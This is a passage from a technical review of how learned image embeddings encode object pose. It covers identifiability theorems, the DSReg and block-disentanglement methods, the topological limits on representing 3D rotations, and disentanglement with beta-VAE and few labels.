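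An embedding can omit a variable entirely when the variables change at different speeds. Suppose one variable has a correlation of 0.99 between frames and another has 0.95. The quadratic function of the slow variable has a correlation of 0.99², or 0.98, which is still higher than the fast variable's. An embedding with two components will therefore store the slow variable twice, once directly and once as its square, and leave out the fast one. Klindt and colleagues saw this in simulations. Avoiding it requires the fastest variable to change less than twice as fast as the slowest, with speed measured by −ln ρ, where ρ is the correlation between frames. A mug that slides slowly while spinning quickly could easily break this condition, and the embedding might then leave out the mug's orientation.

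### A two-joint arm

The Reacher is a simulated robot arm whose two joint angles serve as the true variables. Klindt and colleagues trained image encoders on rendered pictures of it under two conditions. In the Gaussian condition, they drew the angles from standard Gaussians and changed them according to the theorem's rule. The R² for linear prediction of the angles from the embedding rose from 0.67 at ρ = 0.3 to 0.95 at ρ = 0.9 and above.

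In the other condition, the frames came from 10,000 episodes in which a trained policy moved the arm toward goals. The researchers paired frames 1 to 64 steps apart.

| Steps between frames | R², embedding predicted from both angles | R², angle of one joint read from embedding | R², angle of the other joint read from embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.39 | 0.71 | −0.03 |
| 4 | −0.05 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
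| 8 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 16 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| 64 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

Predicting the embedding from both angles never gave a total R² above 0.5, so the embedding was far from a rotated copy of the angles. Predicting each angle from the embedding worked much better, with R² as high as 0.80 for one joint and 0.87 for the other. The version trained on frames eight steps apart might work fairly well for a robot builder who only wants a linear probe.

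The paper attributes the failure to several broken assumptions: the angles were not Gaussian, they wrapped around at their limits, and the joints moved at different speeds. It adds that a goal-directed policy keeps the arm in a small part of its possible range, and recommends training on data closer to a random walk. The experiment doesn't separate these causes, but the published correlations fit the speed explanation for the joint that was sometimes unreadable. Between four steps and sixteen, that joint's speed fell from about three times the other joint's, well over the limit of two, to about twice, and its R² rose from 0.43 to 0.87.

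The two conditions also differed in planning. The researchers drew straight lines in the embedding between 30 pairs of start and goal positions and retrieved the images nearest each line. The Gaussian-trained encoder gave paths about as long as straight lines in the space of true joint angles, while the policy-trained encoder gave longer, curved paths.

Even the successful condition barely tested a central difficulty with angles, which is that they wrap around after a full turn. The joint angles were drawn from a standard Gaussian, which falls outside the range from −π to π only about 0.2% of the time, so the joints almost never went past half a turn and each angle behaved like a position on a line. Klindt and colleagues leave variables on curved spaces, such as full rotations, as an open problem.

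### Using the image to undo the rotation

If LeJEPA training succeeds, the embedding is Qz for some unknown rotation Q, so a single component can still mix a cup's position with a knife's. No statistic of the embedding's values can identify Q, because rotating a standard Gaussian leaves its distribution unchanged. DSReg (dependency-sparsity regularization) is Zheng and colleagues' method for finding Q from the images.

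DSReg relies on different variables affecting different parts of the image. Zheng and colleagues use the term "dependency footprint" for the set of observed quantities that a variable can affect. Suppose an image has four pixels, and the cup's position affects pixels 1 and 2 while the knife's affects pixels 3 and 4. The table of which variable affects which pixel has four active entries. If the embedding instead stores the sum and difference of the two positions, each component affects all four pixels and the table has eight active entries. DSReg looks for the rotation of the embedding that gives the fewest active entries.

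The main requirement, Structural Diversity, is that no two variables have the same footprint. Footprints may overlap, and one may contain another. If a lamp affects all four pixels and the cup affects two of them, the true variables have six active entries and a mixture has eight. Earlier theorems of this kind did not allow nested footprints, which was a serious restriction because lighting affects nearly everything in a picture.

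Counting nonzero effects can fail to distinguish the true variables from a mixture of them, even when each variable affects a different set of observations. In the linear map x₁ = z₁, x₂ = z₁ + z₂, the effects of z₁ on the two observations form the column (1, 1), and those of z₂ form the column (0, 1), so there are three nonzero entries. Rotating the variables by 45 degrees, to (z₁+z₂)/√2 and (z₁−z₂)/√2, changes the columns to (0.71, 1.41) and (0.71, 0), which also have three nonzero entries. The second column contains a zero because raising (z₁−z₂)/√2 increases z₁ and decreases z₂ by the same amount, so their effects on x₂ cancel.

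The theorem therefore also requires no cancellation, meaning that for each observed quantity, no fixed weighted sum of its nonzero derivatives equals zero in every scene. In the linear map, both derivatives of x₂ are 1, so their difference is always zero. If instead x₂ = z₁ + z₂ + sin z₂, the derivatives are 1 and 1 + cos z₂, and no fixed weights make them cancel for every z₂. The 45-degree mixture then has four active entries, while the true variables have three. Under Structural Diversity and no cancellation, the rotation with the fewest active entries achieves the strict form of component alignment, recovering every variable individually, up to its sign and the order of the components.

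Images should usually satisfy the no-cancellation condition, because pixels respond very nonlinearly to movement. Zheng and colleagues tested how much nonlinearity is needed by blending linear and nonlinear observations in a simulation. With purely linear observations, the method returned mixtures. With a nonlinear share of about 10%, the MCC, a measure of component alignment, was already 0.9.

In practice, DSReg works on a trained encoder:

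1. Rescale the embedding so that its components are uncorrelated with variance 1, and freeze the encoder.
2. Choose the observed quantities, such as pixels or pixel values pooled over regions of the image.
3. Pick a set of anchor images. For each, take its nearest neighbors in the embedding and fit a ridge regression that predicts changes in the observed quantities from changes in the embedding. The result is a matrix B of estimated effects.
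4. Search for the rotation R that minimizes the sum of the absolute values of the entries of BRᵀ, averaged over the anchors. Apply R to the embedding.

The last step uses a sum of absolute values instead of a count because a sum is easier to optimize, but the two can give different results. On simulated embeddings that were exact rotations of the true variables, DSReg reached an average MCC of 0.90 instead of 1, and the authors attribute the gap to this substitution. Standard methods that use only the embedding's values, including FastICA, scored about 0.64, no better than the unchanged embedding.

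The results with encoders trained from images were strong:

| Scene | MCC before DSReg | MCC after | Linear R², before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight colored regions, each with its own brightness | 0.625 | 0.958 | 0.918 |
| Eight objects, each moving along its own lane | 0.591 | 0.961 | 0.924 |
| 3DShapes: three colors, plus one object's size, shape and orientation | 0.640 | 0.921 | 0.861 |

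A single component can't predict a variable better than the best weighted sum of all the components, so the MCC can't exceed the square root of the linear R². This gives limits of 0.958, 0.961 and 0.928 for the three scenes. DSReg reached or almost reached all three limits, so nearly all the remaining error came from the encoder.

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether separated variables are more useful for editing and control, in simulations of moving between two rooms, pushing a block, and sliding a puck with a robot arm. The main tests skipped the encoder and used the true state multiplied by a random orthogonal matrix, which assumes that LeJEPA has worked perfectly. In the editing test, a program changed one component, or two in one variant, and retrieved the image whose embedding was closest to the result. An edit succeeded if the intended variable reached its goal and the others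 stayed close to their starting values. In the control test, a linear model predicted each component's change from at most two inputs, and a planner used it to choose among recorded action sequences. DSReg improved the results of both tests. Control error fell from 0.81 to 0.58 in the two rooms, from 1.45 to 1.10 with the block, and from 1.24 to 0.85 with the puck. With encoders trained from pixels, the improvement was smaller, from 0.63 to 0.52.

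These gains depend on limiting the model to a few components. A linear model that used every component could undo the rotation itself, and the scores that used the whole embedding didn't change. DSReg is useful for editing one variable, or when there is too little data to learn how the variables are mixed.

### One object's pose may come out as a block

Applying this theorem to pose raises a difficulty that Zheng and colleagues don't discuss, but that can be inferred from their definitions. A variable's footprint contains every observed quantity that the variable can affect in some scene. If a mug can be anywhere in the picture, moving it in any direction or turning it can change any pixel that its outline can reach. All six pose coordinates therefore have nearly the same footprint.

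When two footprints coincide, every mixture of the two variables has the same number of active entries. In simulations of this case, DSReg could not separate the two variables, but it almost perfectly recovered the plane they span. For the mug, the theorem may therefore guarantee only a block of six components that together contain its pose and nothing else, with the six pose coordinates mixed together.

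A similar problem arises when two objects move around the same table, because each can affect every pixel that shows the table. The object-scene test doesn't cover this case. Although it used pooled pixel features rather than separate measurements of each object, each object had only one coordinate and its own lane, so the objects' footprints didn't overlap.

The practical algorithm may still separate objects when the theorem doesn't apply, because it estimates effects around one anchor image at a time. In any one image, a cup and a knife usually cover different pixels. If the absolute effects of each object's variable on the pixels add up to 1, the total is 2 for the true variables and 2.83 for a 45-degree mixture of them, so the algorithm favors the true ones. This helps much less with separating two coordinates of a single object, because both mostly affect pixels along the same outline.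 For a plain round ball, sideways and vertical movement are equivalent, so the images don't favor one pair of axes over another.

The closest published test used dSprites, a set of images of a single flat shape that varies in type, size, orientation and position. Zheng and colleagues limited orientation to a quarter turn because the shapes look the same at several angles. Linear R² was about 0.53, which limits the MCC to about 0.73, and DSReg reached 0.60 over ten runs. They attribute the low score to the encoder. That explains the low limit, but DSReg also fell 0.13 short of it, which it did not do in the other three scenes. Overlapping footprints would explain the shortfall, but so would an encoder that recovered several variables only partly and along overlapping directions, so the result only weakly supports the inference.

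Recovering only a block is less of a loss than it sounds, because the axes for position are a human choice, as the table's diagonals showed earlier. Even the division between position and orientation depends partly on convention. Moving the origin of the mug's frame by c, from the mug's center to its handle, changes the position from t to t + Rc, which depends on the orientation R. Knowing the block also makes probing easier, because a linear probe for one coordinate has to fit six weights instead of hundreds.

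### Guarantees for blocks

Some theorems are designed to recover blocks of variables. *Block Disentanglement in CRL* (Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) concerns causal representation learning (CRL), which compares data from different conditions to try to recover variables that may influence one another. The paper defines a block as disentangled if some group of embedding components is an invertible function of the block's true variables and depends on nothing else. The function can be nonlinear, so unlike a DSReg block, such a block may not be linearly readable.

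For example, the method might use two collections of pictures with the same lighting, in one of which the mug tends to be further to the left. The ratio of a scene's probabilities in the two collections depends on the mug's position but not on the lamp's brightness, so the gradient of the ratio's logarithm has nonzero entries only for the mug's position. The researchers estimate this gradient by training a classifier to tell the collections apart. They then train an encoder and a decoder to reconstruct the pictures, with a penalty whenever the gradient with respect to the embedding has nonzero entries outside a chosen group of components.

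The theorem allows each new condition to change several variables at once, and which ones change need not be known. It requires that nothing outside the block influence a variable inside it, and that the gradients from the different conditions together span the block. This takes at least as many changed conditions as the block has variables, so a rigid object's pose would need at least six. The theorem also assumes perfect reconstruction, independent samples and a known number of true variables.

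Acartürk and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated robot arm. "Pose" in their experiments means the arm's six joint angles, not the position and orientation of a rigid object. In their first setting, designed to satisfy an older and stricter theorem about individual variables, they changed one joint's distribution at a time. They trained without labels, then used 1,000 labeled samples to fit a scale and offset for each recovered component. The typical (root-mean-square) error ranged from 7 to 27 degrees, depending on the joint. RoboPEPP, a supervised method, had comparable errors with labels for about 6,500 poses, and errors of 2 to 6 degrees with labels for the whole dataset.

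Their other setting used continuous videos and violated most of the assumptions. Frames within a video depended on one another, all the joints moved a little when only one was supposed to, and the embedding had up to 32 components. The researchers reserved six components for the joint angles and measured how well a nonlinear readout could recover the angles from those six. In the 32-component embedding, the penalty raised the R² of this readout from 0.23 to 0.61, but it lowered the R² of a readout from all 32 components from 0.77 to 0.67.

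This result is encouraging, but it is a limited test of disentanglement. The block contained all six joints, and nothing else in the scene varied, so the encoder had no other physical variables to keep out of the block. The result shows that the penalty concentrated information about the arm in the chosen components, but each setting was trained only once. The method also had trouble recovering a joint that stayed hidden from the camera, so the researchers recorded every pose from two viewpoints.

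## Why orientation is harder to encode than position

In the theorem about LeJEPA, each physical variable is a number on a line. Position fits that description, but orientation wraps around, so an embedding needs at least a certain number of components to represent it, whatever the training method.

### One angle

Suppose a camera looks down at a mug on a turntable. Photographs of the mug at 359° and 1° are almost identical, but the numbers are 358 apart. Neural networks compute continuous functions, so a small enough change in the image produces only a small change in the embedding. If one component of the embedding stores the mug's heading in degrees, it must fall from 359 to 1 as the mug turns through those two degrees, passing through every value in between. At some point in that turn, the component equals 180 although the mug faces roughly 0°.

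Rescaling a single component doesn't let it encode every heading. Let f(θ) be the value of any continuous component at heading θ, and let d(θ) = f(θ) − f(θ+180°). This difference changes sign after half a turn, because d(θ+180°) = f(θ+180°) − f(θ) = −d(θ). A continuous function that changes sign must equal zero somewhere, so f has the same value at some pair of opposite headings. A probe given only this component outputs the same heading for both, so it is wrong by at least 90° for one of them.

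Encoding a heading θ as two components, (cos θ, sin θ), solves the wraparound problem by placing each heading on a circle. Headings of 359° and 1° become (0.9998, −0.0175) and (0.9998, 0.0175), which are only 0.035 apart, while opposite headings are 2 apart.

A linear probe can recover cos θ and sin θ perfectly from this embedding. If the probe instead predicts the angle in degrees, and all headings are equally common, its R² is at most 0.61. The low scores for angles that are common in world models can therefore result from the choice of target rather than from the embedding.

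### Three-dimensional rotations

*A Primer on SO(3) Action Representations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts position with orientation. Positions form a flat space that three coordinates cover completely, and two movements give the same result in either order. Rotations form a closed, curved space in which order matters. Turning a book 90° about a vertical axis and then 90° about a horizontal one leaves it facing a different way than making the same turns in the opposite order.

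SO(3), the set of 3D rotations, can be pictured as a solid ball. Every rotation is a turn of at most 180° about some axis, and its point in the ball lies along that axis, at a distance from the center equal to the angle. Half a turn about an upward axis has the same result as half a turn about a downward one, so opposite points on the ball's surface are the same rotation. As an object makes one full turn about a vertical axis, its orientation moves from the center of the ball to the top, reappears at the bottom and returns to the center.

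Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *On the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks*, asked which lists of numbers can describe rotations continuously. They define a representation as a pair of functions, g and f. The function g turns a rotation into a list of d numbers, and f turns the list back into the rotation, so that f(g(R)) = R for every rotation R. The representation is continuous if g is continuous.

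Euler angles, which describe a rotation as three successive turns about fixed axes, fail this test because each angle has the same break as the turntable's after a full turn. They can also jump at steep angles. If an aircraft climbing north at 89° tilts back by 2°, it passes the vertical and its heading jumps from north to south, although it has barely rotated.

Quaternions use four numbers. A turn by α about the unit axis (x, y, z) becomes

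q = (cos(α/2), x sin(α/2), y sin(α/2), z sin(α/2)).

Orientation is harder to encode because q and −q describe the same rotation, so g has to pick one of them. A common rule is to keep the first number positive. Under this rule, a turn of 179° about the z-axis is (0.009, 0, 0, 1.000), while a turn of 181° is (0.009, 0, 0, −1.000). The rotations differ by 2°, but the quaternions are almost as far apart as two unit quaternions can be. Dropping the rule doesn't help, because over a full turn the formula goes from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (−1, 0, 0, 0). As *PosePlaner* (2026) points out, the conversion from quaternions back to rotations is continuous, so the discontinuity is entirely in the encoding step.

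Zhou and colleagues show that every representation with four or fewer numbers has such a break. Since f undoes g, different rotations always have different lists of numbers. If g is also continuous, it creates a copy of SO(3) inside d-dimensional space that may be bent or stretched but has no tears and doesn't touch itself. The result therefore follows if no such copy fits in four or fewer dimensions.

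The space of 3D rotations, SO(3), does not fit in three-dimensional space. An object can turn a little further in any direction from any rotation, so SO(3) has no edge. A copy of it in three-dimensional space would be a solid region of limited size without a boundary, which is impossible. Ruling out four dimensions requires a deeper result from topology, which shows that SO(3) fits in five dimensions but not in four. Choy (2026), in *Training Without Orthogonalization, Inference With SVD*, credits the impossibility result to Stuelpnagel in 1964.

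### How much the missing dimensions cost

Despite the impossibility result, a network can be accurate on nearly all inputs. Kvalheim and Sontag (2025), in *Autoencoding Dynamics*, studied autoencoders, which compress data into a few latent components and then reconstruct it. Their autoencoders had as many components as the data has degrees of freedom, such as one for a turntable or three for free rotation. For a closed space, the worst reconstruction error can't fall below a fixed positive amount. But the reconstruction can be perfect outside an arbitrarily small region, so the average error can be arbitrarily small too.

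If the bad region on the turntable is 2° wide, it contains only about 0.6% of headings. A probe's average score could look excellent even though a safety monitor built on the same component would fail each time the mug turned through that region. Checking the worst errors, or plotting error against angle, would reveal the problem.

Zhou and colleagues trained a small network to convert rotation matrices into various representations, used a fixed formula to convert the results back, and tested it on 100,000 rotations. With Euler angles, quaternions and an axis-angle format, most errors were below 25°, but some reached 180°. With continuous representations that use five or six numbers, no error exceeded 2°.

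### The six-number version

The six numbers are the first two columns of the rotation matrix. The third column adds no information because it is always the cross product of the first two. Rotations of 359° and 1° about the z-axis give lists that are 0.05 apart, so the break at 360° is gone.

A network's six outputs will rarely be the exact columns of a rotation matrix, which must have length 1 and be perpendicular. The Gram–Schmidt procedure corrects them. Call the two output vectors a₁ and a₂:

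1. Divide a₁ by its length to get b₁.
2. Subtract from a₂ the part that points along b₁, which is (b₁·a₂)b₁, and divide the result by its length to get b₂.
3. Take the cross product b₁ × b₂ to get b₃.

Suppose the network outputs a₁ = (3, 4, 0) and a₂ = (−1, 7, 0). Dividing a₁ by its length, 5, gives b₁ = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The dot product b₁·a₂ is 5, and subtracting 5b₁ from a₂ leaves (−4, 3, 0), which normalizes to b₂ = (−0.8, 0.6, 0). The cross product b₁ × b₂ gives b₃ = (0, 0, 1). Together, the three vectors form a rotation of about 53° around the z-axis.

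The procedure fails only if one of the vectors is zero or the two are parallel. Many lists produce the same rotation, as *Representations of 3D Rotations* (2026) notes. For example, doubling a₁ does not change the rotation. This is harmless for reading a pose, but two embeddings with different numbers may describe the same orientation.

Five numbers are enough in principle to represent a 3D rotation continuously, and Zhou and colleagues give a formula for doing so. The five-number version didn't beat the six-number version in any of their main tests, and it did worse at estimating the rotation of a point cloud from an airplane model. They suspect that the extra curvature in the formula distorts the training signal.

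Researchers disagree about whether six numbers or all nine matrix entries are better. Zhou and colleagues got larger errors when they trained on nine and applied Gram–Schmidt afterward. Choy argues for training on nine and then using singular value decomposition (SVD) to find the nearest rotation matrix. Gram–Schmidt never corrects the direction of the first column, a₁, whereas SVD spreads the correction over all three columns. In an earlier study of human body pose that Choy cites, replacing Gram–Schmidt with SVD lowered the error slightly, from 55.6 to 54.8. Both formats are continuous, so the disagreement is about ease of training. The nine matrix entries are a natural target for a linear probe because they are continuous and suit any choice of the object's frame.

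### Latents shaped like rotations

Those experiments specified the format the network had to use. In *Explorations in Homeomorphic Variational Auto-Encoding*, Falorsi, de Haan and colleagues (2018) studied how variational autoencoders (VAEs) encode orientation when trained without labels. VAEs encode each input as a probability distribution and penalize latents whose distribution differs from a prescribed one, usually a Gaussian.

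A Gaussian is a poor fit for angles because it is densest at its center, while the points (cos θ, sin θ) lie on a circle with an empty center. The network can fill the center only by letting another variable set the distance from it, or by cutting the circle so that some nearly identical angles end up far apart. LeJEPA's Gaussian regularizer should have the same difficulty with angles that span a full turn.

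Falorsi and colleagues compared flat latents with latents that were rotations. To produce a rotation, the network output ordinary numbers, which a fixed formula then converted. In a simple test, each input was a list of 64 numbers computed from a random rotation. The researchers measured continuity by following 1,000 smooth paths through the data and counting those on which the latent made a disproportionately large jump.

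| What the network outputs | Reconstruction error | Share of paths with a jump |
|---|---|---|
| Two vectors, as in the six-number version | 0.01 | 0 |
| Quaternion | 0.29 | 0.99 |
| Axis and angle, as separate unit vectors | 0.29 | 1 |
| Axis multiplied by angle (three numbers) | 4.02 | 1 |
| Euler angles (three numbers) | 14.7 | 1 |

These figures are for plain autoencoders, without the penalty on the latents' distribution. Only the two-vector design was continuous, and the designs that used three ordinary real numbers as an intermediate step did worst.

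De Haan and Falorsi (2018) explained this pattern in *Topological Constraints on Homeomorphic Auto-Encoding*. If an encoder outputs a rotation and is continuous and one-to-one on images of the object, it must be discontinuous on some inputs that aren't images of the object. The images from one full turn of the object form a loop. In the space of all possible pixel values, this loop can shrink gradually to a single point, for instance by fading every image to the same uniform gray. An encoder that was continuous everywhere would turn this into a gradual shrinking of the full-turn loop in SO(3), the space of rotations, which is impossible.

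A workable design therefore needs a fixed formula that breaks down somewhere, but at outputs that real images never produce. The formula for axis multiplied by angle never breaks down, which rules it out. The quaternion formula breaks down at zero, which can't be normalized, but its other outputs pass through the sphere of unit quaternions, where every loop can shrink to a point, so it fails for the same reason. The design that keeps axis and angle separate fails because SO(3) doesn't fit inside the space of axis–angle pairs. The two-vector formula breaks down only when a vector is zero or the two are parallel, and the network can keep its outputs well away from both cases.

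### A suitable shape is not enough

Falorsi and colleagues then trained on a million pictures of a cube with differently colored faces and corners, so every orientation looked different. The table gives the negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the model fits the images better.

| Latent | Decoder | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 3 flat components | Ordinary | 140.7 |
| 10 flat components | Ordinary | 64.0 |
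| 30 flat components | Ordinary | 55.7 |
| Rotation, from two vectors | Ordinary | 123.6 |
| Rotation, from two vectors | Rotating | 46.9 |

The rotating decoder stores a learned description of the object, rotates it by the latent rotation, and renders the result. With an ordinary decoder, a latent restricted to rotations did much worse than a 10-dimensional Euclidean latent.

The rotation-shaped latent also relied on two extra training terms. One required a rotation about the camera's line of sight to turn the picture by the same angle. The other penalized large differences between the latents of neighboring orientations, so it needed pairs of similar views, much as the LeJEPA theorem needs pairs of frames. In a separate comparison, the score fell from 235.2 without these terms to 75.6 or 87.4 with one of them and 45.2 with both. The good result therefore came from a lot of built-in knowledge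 about rotation. *Topological Obstructions and How to Avoid Them* (Esmaeili, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) reports that a later study found this kind of VAE generalized poorly to other shapes and tended to use only a small part of SO(3).

The 10 flat components had more than enough room for a continuous copy of SO(3), but the network stored the cube's orientations in disconnected patches. A decoder can work with patches because it only has to recognize each one. They are less useful to a person following an object as it turns, because the latent jumps from patch to patch.

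A flat latent space can still contain circles under other training goals. In *Sensorimotor World Models*, Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026) trained a network, without position or angle labels, to predict the next embedding and to infer the action that occurred between two consecutive embeddings. This training doesn't prescribe an overall distribution for the embeddings. When the scene was a single movable dot, almost all the variation in the 64-component embedding lay in two directions, and a grid of dot positions mapped to a rotated, nearly square grid in that plane. For the two joints of the Reacher arm, the embedding formed a flat torus, with one circle for each joint's angle.

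### Solutions that training misses

Some failures occur even when the embedding has enough components. In *Topological Obstructions to Autoencoding*, Batson, Haaf and colleagues (2021) trained autoencoders on rotation matrices with three, four and five latent components. A perfect solution is impossible with three or four components and possible with five, but the error was about the same in all three cases.

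The experiment also included SU(2) for comparison, a group equivalent to the unit quaternions with q and −q counted as different. Like SO(3), it has three degrees of freedom, and small regions of the two spaces have the same structure. But SU(2) as a whole is a sphere that fits in four dimensions, and the autoencoder reconstructed it almost perfectly with four components. The failure on SO(3) therefore came from the overall shape of SO(3), not from a general difficulty with matrices or three degrees of freedom.

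Five components is a severe test, however. With six, the encoder could copy two columns of the input matrix, but the known five-component solution requires a nonlinear function. The experiment shows that training can fail to find a solution that exists, but it doesn't show that the same failure occurs with wide embeddings.

Esmaeili and colleagues studied how training gets stuck, using images of objects rotated in the image plane. Their encoder outputs a two-dimensional vector, and a fixed step divides the vector by its length to give a point on a circle. Ideally, as the object makes one full turn, the encoder's output goes once around the origin. From random starting weights, training often produced an encoder whose output traced a figure eight instead.

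A typical figure eight, (cos θ sin θ, sin θ), crosses itself at the center. Dividing each point by its length puts headings between 0° and 180° on an arc at the top of the unit circle, from 45° to 135°. The other headings fall on an arc at the bottom and run in the opposite direction. Images at 179° and 181° are nearly identical, but their latents are almost on opposite sides of the circle.

Nearly every heading still has its own latent, so the reconstruction error is low except around the two breaks. Training would have to reverse one arc to repair the figure eight, but different headings would share a latent during the reversal, which would raise the error. Esmaeili and colleagues prove that if the weights change continuously and no two headings ever share a latent, the order of the latents around the circle never changes.

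Another defect is a wrong winding number. The winding number is how many times the latent goes around the circle during one turn of the object, and it has to be 1 or −1. If it is 2, some headings half a turn apart have the same latent. Under continuous training, the winding number can change only if the path of the output vectors crosses the center of the plane. This becomes less likely as training proceeds, because the vectors tend to grow. The loss depends only on a vector's direction, so each update pushes the vector sideways, which makes it slightly longer. In practice, training moves in discrete steps, and the researchers did see winding numbers change, so these defects make training harder but not impossible.

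Their remedy, GF-VAE, replaces the single latent point with a probability distribution on the circle that can have several peaks, and uses the location of the highest peak as the latent. A small change in the weights can make a different peak the highest, so the latent can jump to a better location without passing through high-error arrangements. The table shows how many of 15 runs with different random starts ended with a continuous, one-to-one encoder.

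| Training method | L-shaped block | Teapot | Airplane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| VAE | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| VAE, stronger pull toward an even spread | 2 | 15 | 5 |
| GF-VAE, same stronger pull | 9 | 13 | 7 |
| GF-VAE with a rotating decoder | 10 | 13 | 9 |
| VAE also trained on the true angles | 15 | 13 | 0 |

GF-VAE helped with the block and the airplane, but a stronger pull toward an even spread was enough for the teapot. More surprisingly, labels weren't enough for the airplane. When the block varied in both angle and color, so the correct latent space was a torus, the ordinary VAE succeeded in 1 of 15 runs and GF-VAE in 7. All these tests used circles or pairs of circles, and the researchers note that these defects are harder to define and measure in higher-dimensional spaces like SO(3).

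### What kinds of correspondence remain possible

The number of components needed to encode orientation depends on how freely the object can turn. One is enough for an upright mug that never turns more than, say, 170° either way from a reference direction. Two are enough if the mug can turn all the way around. An object that can tumble into any orientation needs at least five, and six or nine are easier to work with. These counts assume that every orientation looks different, which is not true of symmetrical objects.

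A group of components can therefore correspond to orientation alone, which meets the looser definition of component alignment. The strict definition requires one component for each degree of freedom, which is impossible for an object that can take any orientation because three continuous components can't distinguish all rotations.

Three components can still encode orientation over part of its range. *Learning Tangent Bundles and Characteristic Classes with Autoencoder Atlases* (2026) uses several encoders, each covering one region of a closed space, and functions that convert between their outputs where the regions overlap. The encoders cover the space together, like the flat maps in an atlas of the globe. Applied to orientation, this method would give three meaningful numbers at a time, but interpreting them would require knowing which encoder produced them.

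Keeping position and orientation separate also takes extra components. A freely tumbling object needs three components for position and at least five for orientation, so at least eight in total, although its pose has only six degrees of freedom. Mixing the two can reduce the number. For example, a heading θ and a position x along a line fit in two components, (eˣ cos θ, eˣ sin θ), instead of the three needed to store them separately. The direction from the origin gives the heading, and the distance gives the position. Training a network with a very narrow embedding may therefore favor mixing position with orientation, even though the mixture is harder for a person to read.

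## Networks trained to separate pose from object class

Ordinary training can mix position, orientation and class in the same components, so some researchers have changed the training to separate them. Their networks have one part for pose and another for the object's identity or shape. The networks differ mainly in how much information is provided during training. Some are trained only on images, while others are also given a few labels, the motion between two images, the laws of physics or the exact pose of every object.

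### Early designs

Geoffrey Hinton, Alex Krizhevsky and Sida Wang proposed the transforming autoencoder in 2011. It consists of small groups of neurons called capsules, each of which outputs the x and y coordinates of a visual part and the probability that the part is present. During training, the network receives an image and the size of a shift, adds the shift to every capsule's coordinates, and learns to produce the shifted image from the result. Moving the image by 3 pixels along one axis must therefore add 3 to that coordinate, so the coordinates have to track position, although their origin can differ between capsules. In a 2017 version by Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Hinton, each capsule outputs a vector whose length represents the probability that the part is present and whose direction represents the part's pose and other properties.

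Tejas Kulkarni and colleagues built the Deep Convolutional Inverse Graphics Network in 2015. Computer graphics turns a scene description into a picture, and their network was meant to do the reverse. They grouped the training images so that only one factor, such as the direction of the face or the light, changed within each batch. In each batch, they let one component of the embedding vary and replaced the others with their batch averages. The network could then reconstruct the images only by storing the changing factor in that component.

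### Images alone

Both of those designs require knowing what changed between images. Irina Higgins and colleagues dropped this requirement in *beta-VAE* (2017). β-VAE is a variational autoencoder with an extra weight β in its loss:

loss = reconstruction error + β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ N(0, I)).

Here q(z|x) is the Gaussian that the encoder outputs for image x, with a mean and a noise level for each component. The KL divergence measures how far this Gaussian is from a standard Gaussian. Setting β to 1 gives an ordinary VAE, and raising β penalizes stored information more heavily.

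The noise can lead the network to keep variables in separate components. Suppose a component's noisy values have mean 0 and variance 1 over the whole dataset. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the component's average KL penalty is −ln σ, so greater precision increases the penalty. Suppose also that a good reconstruction requires an object's size to within 0.1 and its angle to within 0.4. Storing them separately gives a total penalty of −ln 0.1 − ln 0.4, or about 3.2. If the two components instead store 45-degree mixtures, both need noise of about 0.1, because noise in either one affects the size. The total penalty is then about 4.6. If size and angle needed the same precision, mixing them would not increase the penalty. The advantage of separate components therefore depends on how strongly each variable affects the pixels, whereas DSReg relies on which pixels each variable affects.

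Higgins and colleagues found separate components for position, size and rotation on dSprites, a set of images of flat shapes. On pictures of chairs, changing one component turned the chair, another altered its width, and a third altered the style of its legs. To score how well the factors were separated, they generated pairs of sprite images that shared the value of one factor, averaged the differences between the embeddings in each pair, and trained a linear classifier to identify the shared factor. The classifier was right about 99% of the time with β-VAE and 62% with an ordinary VAE.

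A network can score 100% on this measure without separating one of the factors, because the classifier can identify that factor by elimination when all the others have changed.

Francesco Locatello and colleagues tested how dependable such methods are in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019), which also contains the impossibility proof mentioned earlier. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets, using six methods including β-VAE. The random seed and hyperparameters, such as β, mattered more than the choice of method. Some runs separated the factors well, but the researchers found no reliable way to identify those runs without labels.

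Images of a chair turning as one component of the embedding changes are evidence only about the training run that produced them. If someone looked through many runs to find that one, their selection provided supervision that the training lacked.

### A hundred labels

In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) argued that researchers should make this supervision explicit, and measured how much is needed. They trained another 52,000 models on four datasets, with 100 or 1,000 labeled images each. For dSprites, 100 images are about 0.01% of the dataset.

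One use of the labels was to choose among trained models. The researchers trained 36 versions of each method without labels, using six random seeds for each of six hyperparameter settings, and picked the version that scored best on the labeled images. For two of the three scores they tried, 100 labels were enough to identify good models.

The other use was to add the labels to the training loss. If zᵢ is the true value of factor i, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and rᵢ is component i of the embedding, the added term is

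−Σᵢ [zᵢ log s(rᵢ) + (1 − zᵢ) log(1 − s(rᵢ))],

where s is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The term is smallest when s(rᵢ) = zᵢ. It therefore assigns each factor to a particular component, which the β-VAE loss can't do. With 100 labels, this approach produced the best model in 70.5% of comparisons across datasets and scores. A network trained only on the labeled images did worse than networks that also learned from the unlabeled ones.

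Using crude labels only slightly reduced the advantage of training on them. It fell to 64.8% when the researchers sorted each factor's values into at most five bins, and to 67.5% when each label had a 10% chance of being random. When they labeled only two of the factors, the two approaches performed equally well. They recommend labeling many factors roughly instead of a few precisely.

This added term stores each angle as a single number, so the number must still jump at some angle if the object can turn all the way around.

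### A latent that obeys physics

Mason, Allen-Blanchette and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Predict 3D Rotational Dynamics from Images of a Rigid Body*, avoided the jump by constraining the latent to SO(3). Their encoder outputs six numbers, which the Gram–Schmidt procedure turns into a rotation matrix. They trained it without orientation labels on videos of freely rotating cubes, prisms and satellites.

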